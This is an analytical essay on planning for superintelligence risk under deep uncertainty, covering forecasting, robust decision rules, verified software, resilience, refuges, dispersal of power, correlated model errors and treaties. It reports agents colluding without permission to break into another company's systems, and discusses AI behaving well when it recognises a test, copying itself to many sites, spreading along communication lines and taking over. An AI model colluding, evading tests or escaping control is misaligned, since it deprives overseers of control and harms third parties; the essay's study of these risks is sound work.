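Some of these forecasts have been very good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that the best models' Brier scores had improved by about 0.015 in a year and that superforecasters still led by 0.017. Extending the trend, it projected that AI would catch up on data questions in June 2026, on market questions in August and overall in November. AI systems matched the superforecasters on data questions in May and ranked above them on market questions by July, when the institute judged that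 overall parity had probably arrived too. The projected date for overall parity was about four months too late but well within the stated range of January 2026 to November 2027.

Forecasting enthusiasts did worse on a single event. In July 2026, Metaculus users gave a 15 percent chance that a bot would win that summer's Cup, and one did. Their Brier score for the question was 0.72, almost three times as bad as the 0.25 they would have scored by guessing 50 percent. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 15 percent chance should happen about one time in seven.

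Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still thinks this was probably true at the time, but he now considers AI close to human performance. Anyone who planned around his earlier judgement would have had about a year before it was out of date.

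Knowing the subject does not guarantee better forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its later paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. Only some of the questions were about AI, and the tournament did not test whether anyone could foresee what a particular system would do.

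Trend lines are little help in predicting how AI systems will behave in a particular situation. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a security test cooperated without permission and broke into another company's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, had to reconstruct their behaviour afterwards in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

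The incident is evidence of unexpected cooperation over a short period, but it does not show that the agents could plan years ahead. It also shows that systems below superintelligence can already act in ways that outsiders understand only later. Vinge's principle may not be the explanation, because the difficulty of understanding the agents need not have come from a capability gap. A large group of agents can surprise people who could have understood each step, because nobody was watching the right steps at the time.

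## Planning for robustness

Planning for robustness means looking for safeguards that work whether or not anyone predicts what an AI will do. For example, a test network with no working connection to other companies' computers would have prevented July's break-in even if nobody foresaw that the agents would cooperate. Policy analysts and engineers developed methods for this kind of planning while working on problems such as drought, and some of these methods apply to AI better than others.

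### Deep uncertainty

Insurers can price fire insurance because they have records of millions of houses, but nobody has such records for superintelligence. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls a decision deeply uncertain when people do not know or cannot agree on how the main forces affect one another, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results.

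People disagree about AI in all these ways. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superior planning to overcome a lack of resources, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people with AI tools to keep up, so the two pairs give very different odds of disaster. Even people who agreed on the odds might disagree about how long to delay medical progress for a slightly lower risk. *Radical Optionality* adds that experts disagree about what form transformative AI will take and which policies would suit it, and warns that waiting for answers is also risky.

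Lempert and his co-authors use an example to show how unreliable any single long-term forecast is. In 1893, 74 American commentators predicted life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, while another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Some of the 74 forecast well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would.

Their method, robust decision making, therefore starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to test the plan in hundreds or millions of possible futures and look for those in which it fails. They revise the plan and test it again until it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in most of the futures and by the standards of the different people involved.

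### A water plan tested on 200 futures

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used the method. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75 percent more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Analysts from RAND, an American research institute, tested the plan in 200 cases up to 2030. They counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate.

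The plan failed in nearly 120 cases. It typically failed only when there was at least 10 percent less rain, at least 3 percent less water seeped into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The analysts then tested a version with the same first steps, in which the agency would compare supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That version failed in only about 30 cases. Adding more recycling and storing water from wet years reduced the number to 25.

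These numbers come from a model, so they are evidence that the new plan performs better in futures the analysts had thought of. Most of the improvement came from checking and correcting, as in the pinball example.

Correction is harder with AI than with drought, because an AI might hide a problem by behaving well when it recognises a test. There may also be no time to correct a failure. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, notes that some projects allow no second attempt, such as a superintelligence that governs the world. An adaptive plan for AI therefore needs warning signs that appear well before the danger. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose "if-then" commitments, under which an AI reaching a set level of capability or risk would trigger a response agreed in advance.

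### How the decision rule changes the choice

Testing plans on many futures still leaves the question of how to choose between a plan that is excellent in most futures and one that is tolerable in all of them. In the invented example below, a government can let AI development go at full speed, slow it down and harden society's defences, or halt it. The most capable AI may turn out to be a weak strategist, a strong one with limited means, or a strong and hostile one. Higher numbers are better:

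| Plan | Weak strategist | Strong but limited | Strong and hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Slower and hardened | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Halt | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Suppose the government gives these futures probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected value of a plan is its average payoff, weighted by these probabilities. Full speed has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 75. The expected value is 63 for hardening and 35 for a halt, so a government that maximises expected value chooses full speed.

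This answer depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend asking how much such probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. If the "weak" future stays twice as likely as the "limited" one, hardening becomes better than full speed when the chance of a hostile AI exceeds about 36 percent, and a halt becomes better than hardening at about 86 percent. The answer also depends on the scores. If full speed with a hostile AI scored below −120 instead of 0, hardening would be the best choice even with the original probabilities.

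Other rules don't use probabilities. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, developed a theory of statistics around minimising the greatest possible loss. The equivalent rule for payoffs is maximin, which picks the plan with the best worst case. The worst payoffs here are 0, 30 and 35, so maximin picks the halt. It would still pick the halt if hardening were worth 34 against a hostile AI, even though the government would then give up 35 points in one future and 25 in another to gain one point in the third.

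The statistician Leonard Savage preferred to look at regret, which is the difference between a plan's payoff and the best payoff available in the same future. Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, discussed this alternative in response to Wald's work. The best payoffs in the three futures are 100, 60 and 35, which gives these regrets:

| Plan | Weak strategist | Strong but limited | Strong and hostile | Largest regret |
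|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| Slower and hardened | 30 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Halt | 65 | 25 | 0 | 65 |

Minimax regret picks hardening, the plan whose largest regret is smallest. But the rule has the odd flaw that adding a new plan can change its choice among the existing ones. Suppose someone proposes a reckless fourth plan worth 110 if the AI is weak and nothing otherwise. None of these rules would choose it, but it raises the best payoff in the weak-AI future to 110. Hardening's largest regret rises to 40, while full speed's stays at 35, so minimax regret now picks full speed.

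Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim presented in a 2001 book, starts with a best estimate and asks how wrong it can be before a plan gives an unacceptable result. One simple way to apply it here is to suppose that a share *h* of the probability really belongs to whichever future is worst for the plan:

worst average = (1 − *h*) × expected value + *h* × worst payoff

If the government needs an average of at least 50, full speed meets the requirement until *h* reaches 33 percent, because (1 − 0.33) × 75 is about 50. Hardening tolerates an error of 39 percent, and a halt never reaches 50. The choice depends on how much the government needs:

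| Required average | Error full speed tolerates | Error hardening tolerates | Error a halt tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 9% | cannot reach 60 |
| 50 | 33% | 39% | cannot reach 50 |
| 35 | 53% | 85% | any |

A government that insists on 60 should choose full speed, one that needs 50 should harden, and one content with 35 should halt. So three governments could agree on every payoff in the table and on the probabilities, and still have reason to choose differently.

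### An opponent who looks for the gap

The main objection to applying these methods to AI is that they assume future events do not respond to the plan. That assumption is reasonable for droughts, which occur regardless of a water system's weaknesses, but a capable opponent looks for the case that the planners left off their list.

Suppose a computer network has 100 ways in, and the defenders have a 99 percent chance of having blocked each one. An attacker who tries one at random has a 1 percent chance of getting in. But if the risks are independent, the chance that all 100 are blocked is only about 37 percent, so an attacker who can try them all has about a 63 percent chance. In the invented example, hardening was worth 30 against a hostile AI. If the AI always finds a gap and that value drops to 0, hardening's largest regret rises to 35, and hardening no longer ranks above full speed under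 minimax regret.

RAND has used robust decision making to analyze a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which the US Congress was deciding whether to renew in 2007. According to Lempert and colleagues, the analysts varied 17 uncertain quantities over thousands of runs and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack costing more than 40 billion dollars and how much Congress would pay to uninsured victims. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. Two government bodies had reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing. The analysts did not need to know how terrorists would carry out an attack, because their question was who should pay for it, but people trying to stop an attack usually do need to know.

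In robust decision making, a computer searches for futures in which the plan fails. Defenders can reply that this search already acts as a kind of opponent, but it can find only the failures that its model can represent. Even in Go, which has fixed rules, KataGo remained beatable after nine rounds of training against attackers. In a richer domain, the list of possible attacks would be even less complete.

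### Protecting against whole classes of action

Planners can protect against a class of actions instead of particular plots. Turchin similarly distinguishes measures for specific risks, such as a stockpile of flu vaccine, from general measures that might also help with unknown ones. He points out that people can never be sure a list of specific risks is complete.

Respirators, for example, filter out an airborne virus whether or not anyone has seen it before. Memory-safe programming languages are a more exact example. In older languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for it, and attackers exploit such mistakes to take control of computers. Rust, a memory-safe language, rejects most code that could do this, or stops the program when it tries, so the programmer does not need to guess which mistake an attacker would find. Fist and colleagues propose using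 AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, which they say would eliminate whole classes of vulnerabilities.

Defenders can also reduce the number of actions open to an opponent. If they close 90 of the 100 ways into the network by disconnecting equipment that does not need to be online, their chance of blocking every open way in rises from 37 to about 90 percent, even though they are no better at blocking any single one. An operator can likewise let an AI perform only the actions on an approved list, much as a chess server accepts only legal moves. This is safer than listing forbidden actions, because anything the operator has not thought of is forbidden by default.

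Limiting what an AI can do makes it less useful to its owner, and many organisations are giving AI more to do. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that the ability to guard against the risks is not keeping up.

### Mathematically verified software

Barak and Edelman list three ways to deal with bad actors: preventing harmful acts, deterring them through punishment, and teaching people not to want to commit them. Most research on losing control of AI has pursued alignment, the equivalent of teaching. Barak and Edelman think researchers have given up on prevention too easily. They suggest people with AI tools could vastly increase the amount of formally verified software and so protect sensitive systems from hacking.

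To verify a program formally, engineers state exactly what it must always do and then prove that it does so for every possible input. Testing cannot achieve this. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10^22 years. RESI, an institute that aims to make superintelligence safe by design, also argues that testing can find failures but cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent.

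The main obstacle has been the labor that proofs require. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300. Barak and Edelman's proposal looks more practical now than in 2022, because AI systems have since produced difficult mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The defenders would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since the checker would reject a faulty one. People would still have to make sure that the statement being proved was the one they wanted.

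Verified software is also useful if no hostile AI ever appears. Barak and Edelman stress that it would protect people against today's human criminals, so a government would have little to regret if the AI turned out to be a weak strategist.

However, a proof covers only what it describes. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a way to extract secrets from a computer by exploiting how its processor guesses which instructions will come next. Even a correct program could leak data this way. An attacker can also bribe or deceive an employee, whom no proof describes. RESI plans to study whether guarantees survive when verified parts are combined into larger systems that include people and institutions.

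### Making society more resilient

Some researchers want to prepare society for attacks and accidents that get past such defences. RAND (2026) argues that the central goal of AI policy should be resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Interest is growing quickly, and the OpenAI Foundation has committed 25 billion dollars to the subject. But according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, more than 50 experts could not entirely agree on a definition of resilience.

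In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that go beyond aligning models and keeping them away from people who would misuse them. They also reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle posed by organisations, laws and habits.

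Fist and colleagues propose "Operation Patchlight", a three-year effort to use the best AI to find and repair holes in open-source code before attackers exploit them. They also want companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. They want the US government to keep a reserve of respirators and to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that checks travellers, wastewater and hospitals for new pathogens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes measures that make a shock less likely or less severe, as DNA screening would, from those that keep essential services running during one, as respirators would.

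Most of the evidence that such measures work comes from computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that internet worms once caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster fixes, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Governments did not have to restrict access to computers. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software strange inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download them, but they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

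This is good evidence that a superhuman tool does not automatically favour attackers. It is weaker evidence about a superhuman strategist, because a fuzzer does not choose its target, conceal its purpose or deceive an employee over the phone. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the change was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

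Biology gives less reason for confidence. Fist and colleagues think attackers have a massive advantage because attacking is cheaper and faster than defending. AI can supply the knowledge that attackers mostly lack more quickly than the factories and equipment that defenders mostly lack. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can restrict now. As of mid-2025, studies had not found that AI gave novices significant help in making biological weapons, though models have improved since.

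Speed matters in both fields. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies risks, considers responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. It defines resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Fist and colleagues estimate that openly available and Chinese models are about eight months behind the best American ones. Defenders with early access to a new model would therefore have roughly eight months to complete the cycle before many others had the same capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the US government is ready, because resilience requires many agencies to work together and the government's record so far is poor.

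Measuring resilience raises the adaptive-opponent problem again. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with advanced AI. Researchers would choose these indicators partly by working out how shocks might come about. A country could therefore score well against every shock they considered and still be unprepared for one that nobody had imagined.

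### Whether a large enough gap defeats any defence

Many people who worry about superintelligence think that hardening would only delay defeat. Barak and Edelman say that much of the field expects AI may become too powerful for prevention or deterrence to work. The reasoning follows from Yudkowsky's air conditioner example. People can protect only against the kinds of action they know about, and an attack that used an undiscovered fact about physics or human psychology might not be one of them. A wider capability gap would make such an attack more likely.

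Some defences would hold against even a vastly more capable AI. In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that one kind of cipher is unbreakable. The sender combines the message with a secret random key of the same length and uses the key only once. An intercepted message of three letters could then equally well stand for YES, CAT or any other three letters, depending on the key. No amount of intelligence could reveal more than the length, because the intercepted letters contain no other information about the message.

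But a superintelligence could try to steal the key or persuade someone to read out the message instead of attacking the cipher. The counter-view is therefore much stronger for whole systems, which include people and equipment, than for their best-understood parts. Chess games in which the stronger player accepts a handicap suggest that a large enough one can still protect the weaker side, but players learned how large it had to be by losing many games.

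Someone who accepts the counter-view should give hardening a payoff of 0 against a hostile AI. If the other payoffs stay the same and the "weak" future is still twice as likely as the "limited" one, hardening never has the highest expected value. Full speed is best until the chance of a hostile AI reaches 58 percent, and a halt is best above that. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is very likely, want governments to stop development instead of building better defences.

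Anyone who thinks that defences fail only when the capability gap between AI and humans becomes very large has a reason both to harden defences and to seek an agreement to halt AI development. Fist and colleagues argue that greater resilience could raise the level of AI capability at which governments would need to slow development. Hardening would then give people more time to negotiate a halt, provided they started negotiating before the defences became useless.

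## Planning by dispersal

Even well-built defences sometimes fail, so people can also plan to limit how much a single failure destroys. A bank that keeps copies of its records in several cities can recover them after a fire in any one city. People have proposed the same approach to disasters as large as a hostile superintelligence, but they differ on what to disperse. Some want to put people in refuges or on other planets. Others want to divide power among many states, firms and institutions, or to run varied technical systems, such as electricity grids and AI models, separately from one another.

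### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose that ten sites each have a 50 percent chance of failing, and that the failure of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all ten fail is:

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

That is about once in 1,000 times. Now add a 20 percent chance of a single cause that reaches every site, such as a fault in software they all use. The chance of losing all ten becomes:

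0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.201

The common cause makes total loss about 200 times as likely, and building more sites hardly helps:

| Number of sites | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 20.0% |

The first few sites are worth having in either case. But someone who already has five would gain far more by halving the chance of the common cause, which lowers the risk to about 13 percent, than by building a thousand more sites.

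The risk of failures from a common cause is also harder to estimate. Operators who run ten sites for a year gain ten site-years of experience with local faults, but only one year with anything that would strike every site at once.

### Refuges on Earth

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) quotes several advocates of permanently occupied shelters, including Jason Matheny, who cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a refuge housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances in a range of disasters. The first populations of the Americas and Polynesia may each have had fewer than 100 founders. Repopulating the Earth from so few people would take thousands of years, which Matheny considered a small setback compared with extinction. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) examines how refuges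 could work without relying on the surface. Their occupants could, for example, make food chemically and use groundwater or ice to carry away waste heat.

Beckstead is more doubtful, partly because many people already live in something like a refuge. Switzerland has enough shelter space for its whole population, American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days, and more than 100 peoples live largely without outside contact. A new refuge matters only if its occupants survive a catastrophe and can then help civilisation recover in a way nobody outside could.

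Few disasters meet both conditions. Earthquakes would leave plenty of survivors elsewhere, and a runaway AI could probably find and destroy the people inside a refuge. After severe climate change, the occupants would come out to a damaged planet. Beckstead thinks refuges are more promising for a global food crisis or a social collapse, where they would add little to the world's food or population but might offer isolation and an organised group.

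Isolation is better suited to a disease, and the COVID-19 pandemic tested it on whole populations. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia, which kept infections low for about two years. But before the paper had finished peer review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia had decided to open its borders. Their success is good evidence that large, ordinary societies can act as refuges for a while, but weaker evidence that they could keep out a pathogen designed to get past their controls.

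Turchin's Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe. If that fails, Plan B is to survive it, and Plan C is to leave records for whoever comes next, such as engraved metal disks and frozen DNA buried near the Moon's poles. He guesses that, if catastrophe is otherwise certain, prevention has a 10 percent chance of working, survival measures 1 percent, and records less than 0.01 percent. He wants people to prepare all three at once, since nobody can start building a bunker after the disaster begins, and he favours old submarines and remote islands as refuges because they are cheap. How much to spend on refuges would depend on the planner's decision rule as well as on these guesses.

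### Settlements in space

A supervolcano or asteroid strike on Earth would not reach a settlement on Mars. Humanity might survive indefinitely if it kept adding settlements and the dangers to each were independent. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that many dangers are not independent. War and tyranny on one planet make them somewhat more likely on others, and Ord considers the danger from unaligned AI almost completely correlated between planets. One reason, according to Turchin, is that an AI could travel along communication lines.

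*Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that a transmission needs a receiver, so a settlement that cut itself off might escape. This is a fair answer for an AI that spreads only as data, but isolation would not stop one that could build a spacecraft. The settlers would also have to avoid building a dangerous AI of their own.

*Security among the stars* describes a trade-off between a settlement's security and its economic viability. Settlers who isolated themselves by refusing all incoming software, for instance, would have to write their own fixes for their air and water systems. Ordinary breakdowns may therefore be most dangerous to the settlements most likely to survive an AI on Earth.

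### An opponent that looks for every site

Unlike an asteroid, an intelligent opponent can destroy one refuge and then go on to the next. Such an opponent is a common cause of failure, because it threatens every site with the same skill and motive.

For example, Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) how the United States and the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles on submarines during the Cold War. Strategists thought it practically impossible for either side to destroy the other's whole fleet in a first strike, which made both sides less tempted to attack. Bostrom then imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Each side would have as many submarines as before, but an attacker could now sink them all at once. A superintelligence might similarly be able to find refuges that people had hidden from one another and destroy them all at once.

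Dispersal can still help if the opponent has to attack the sites one at a time. If each attack has a 10 percent chance of being noticed, and one alarm is enough to save the remaining sites, the opponent would take ten sites unnoticed about 35 percent of the time, but fifty sites only about 0.5 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that people can respond effectively to an alarm and that the opponent cannot attack every site at once. It might be able to do so if all the sites used the same software.

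Dispersal therefore helps most against accidents and natural disasters that affect one area. It helps somewhat against an AI that has limited access or must work slowly, and least against one that can reach every site at the same time. An AI can also disperse itself, and has reason to, by keeping copies in several places. People might then be trying to find every site.

### Dividing power

Advocates of fragmented power observe that most threats to humanity's survival come from enormous destructive power in the hands of a few. They therefore care less about whether the powerful have good intentions than about how much power they have. An AI that faithfully serves its owner could still make that owner a tyrant, while a malevolent AI with little power would be a minor problem. The advocates accept that divided systems, such as parliaments or computers with backups, are slower and more wasteful.

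In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann apply this reasoning to AI. They regard civilisation as an existing superintelligence made up of people, machines, companies and states, with no single goal. In their view, it serves human interests fairly well, though imperfectly, because most dealings within it are voluntary and so each side expects to gain. They would preserve this arrangement by releasing many AIs that serve different people and keep one another in check. Developers would then not need to settle what humanity ultimately wants, a question philosophers have disputed for thousands of years.

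Peterson and colleagues take the United States Constitution as their model. In their view, its framers aimed to avoid tyranny rather than design an ideal government, and accepted gridlock as a consequence. They think AI developers should likewise concentrate on ruling out the worst cases.

They also respond to people who expect the first superintelligence to take over suddenly. They argue that makers who can control it well enough to give it the right goal can also stop it from taking over and spread the technology instead. This shows that dispersal is an alternative to building a benevolent ruler, but not that people will have the necessary control, and both plans fail without it. They also concede that a sudden takeover is more likely than a gradual transition that would give rival AIs time to develop.

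The AIs could check one another only if none could break into the others, so the plan depends on secure computers. Peterson and colleagues point to verified software such as seL4 but are less hopeful that people will adopt it, since security measures rarely become widespread if they increase the computing resources software needs by even 3 percent.

If AIs do all work better than people, most people will have nothing to sell. The paper also suggests giving everyone alive on a certain day an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, mostly in trust at first, so that each person has something to trade. This would spread ownership widely, but the shares would be worth something only as long as powerful AIs respected them.

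The comparison with a constitution is weakest in assuming that the parties are separate. Judges and legislators are different people with different ambitions, but a million copies of one AI model could share the same hidden goal, even if each serves a different customer. In July's break-in, agents that were supposed to work separately ended up working together.

Rival powers can also fear one another. In discussing advanced weapons, Peterson and colleagues describe a trap in which nobody wants a war, but each side has reason to strike first in case another does. They see no simple answer.

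### When one failure is enough

With refuges, humanity is lost only if all of them fail. With weapons, a single failure can be enough. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of a million people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of disaster would be about 63 percent. With ten million such people, disaster would be almost certain. Independence makes things worse here because each additional person adds another chance of disaster.

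Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but a few would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm a single success can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

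AI could spread abilities of this kind by giving many people the knowledge that only specialists now have. Bostrom does not claim that such an easy and destructive technology exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance, which would concentrate power. Turchin similarly expects every version of Plan A to end in a global system of surveillance and control that uses some form of AI. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

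Protection against terrorists conflicts directly with protection against concentrated power, because a government strong enough to stop every terrorist is also a single institution that an AI or a dictator could capture. People could try to disperse the power to make decisions while restricting the power to destroy, for example by letting many firms offer AI services but few handle dangerous viruses. General-purpose AI models make this harder because the same model may help one person repair software and another attack it. Wide release is easier to justify in computer security, where automated bug-finding tools called fuzzers mainly helped defenders, than in biology.

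The same arithmetic applies to settlements around other stars. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers disasters that one settlement could inflict on all the others, such as releasing armed spacecraft that build copies of themselves. If each settlement had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing such a disaster in a century, the total risk per century would be about 10 percent with 1,000 settlements and nearly 100 percent with 100,000. The post puts the probability that such disasters are possible at all between 20 and 70 percent, "depending on the day".

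If they are possible, humanity would want enough settlements to survive local disasters but few enough to coordinate. Distance makes coordination difficult. Even the nearest star is more than four light years away, so a question and its answer would take over eight years. The post considers a central enforcer that limits how much each settlement can own, but the enforcer could become corrupt or cause the disaster itself.

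### Whether different AI models fail together

Organisations that use AI often rely on dispersal without calling it that. For instance, they may use one company's model to check the work of another's. This adds little protection if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

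Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who used various models to rank job applicants, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings were random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but an applicant whom one model misjudged could not count on the other 19 employers to correct the mistake.

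Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by:

(1 + 2*r*) / 3

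With a correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, the average of all three has only about 15 percent less variance than one model alone. With a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of the human forecasters Spiro uses for comparison, it would have 53 percent less. However, the human figure comes from other research, and the measure exaggerates shared mistakes. For example, two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because their forecasts would be compared with the same outcomes.

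*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) suggests that models may fail together because some questions are hard for everyone, rather than because the models are unusually alike. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. But they found that difficulty is hard to separate from similarity. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, any mistake the models shared made the question look hard, so the models seemed independent. The similarity became visible when they added other kinds of model.

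If someone relies on several models as safeguards and all of them miss the same attack, the safeguards have failed, whichever side of this dispute is right. The reason they all missed it still affects the remedy, because replacing one model with a more unusual one will not help if the attack is hard for every model to detect.

Variety seems to help when people choose it carefully. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If a program can compress two models' answers much further together than separately, the answers share patterns. Pairs with the fewest shared patterns still failed together on other tests more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the pairs with the most. Choosing models whose answers differed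 in meaning had almost no effect on shared failure. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

These studies measured ordinary errors, whereas an attacker would look for one weakness that many models share. Go players have already found one such weakness. The trick of surrounding a ring of stones worked against several top programs as well as KataGo. An organisation that uses two different models as safeguards should therefore check whether an attack that defeats one also defeats the other.

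## Planning by cooperation

Robustness makes an attack harder and dispersal limits what it can destroy, while cooperation removes some of the reasons to attack. People could make agreements with AI systems, or with one another about whether to build them. When governments make an agreement with one another, each has to anticipate only the other governments, whose abilities and goals are much like its own, and not a superintelligence.

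### Drexler's case against racing

Rivals may build dangerous AI even if they would all prefer that nobody did. If two states each accept a 10 percent risk of losing control of their own AI rather than fall behind, and the risks are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one loses control. Both would suffer the consequences. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk to avoid losing to a rival. By contrast, before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

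The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that states have less reason to race than they think, because none of them can know that it would win. New methods keep reducing the computing power that AI needs, so a state can learn little about a rival's progress by counting its chips. A state also cannot be sure that its own secrets are safe, since Chinese hackers had been inside American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered them in 2023. Even a lead in AI might not produce weapons that work in battle. A state that expected to lose for good might do something desperate, such as setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to disable its rival's data centres with an electromagnetic pulse.

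Drexler is more confident about the long run. He expects AI to expand production so much that rivals would gain far more from sharing than from fighting. He suggests they start by working together on safety standards, defensive technology and ways to verify each other's promises, none of which requires a state to give up its current position.

The main objection is that uncertainty restrains only those who judge it correctly. Suppose that winning a race is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth nothing, and an agreement is worth 60 to each side. If both states think their chances are even, racing is worth 50 and they should agree. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, racing seems worth 70 and both will race, although they cannot both be right. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars usually begin when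 nations disagree about their relative strength. Drexler also concedes that one side might eventually gain an obvious lead. The leader would then have less reason to compromise, and the other side would have more reason to strike before it was too late.

### A treaty to stop

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to beat humanity as reliably as Stockfish beats people at chess, so they want governments to stop anyone from building one. Their book proposes an international ban under which inspectors would monitor all large collections of advanced AI chips. They suggest limiting anyone outside the monitored sites to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. The ban would also cover research into more efficient AI, and countries that joined would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre as a last resort.

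This plan avoids the problem of anticipation almost completely. If nobody builds a superintelligence, nobody needs to know what it would want or how it would pursue it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that states would comply with a halt, and expect them to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Some proposals would stop development once an AI showed dangerous abilities such as hacking, but those are the abilities that armed forces want. Without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on.

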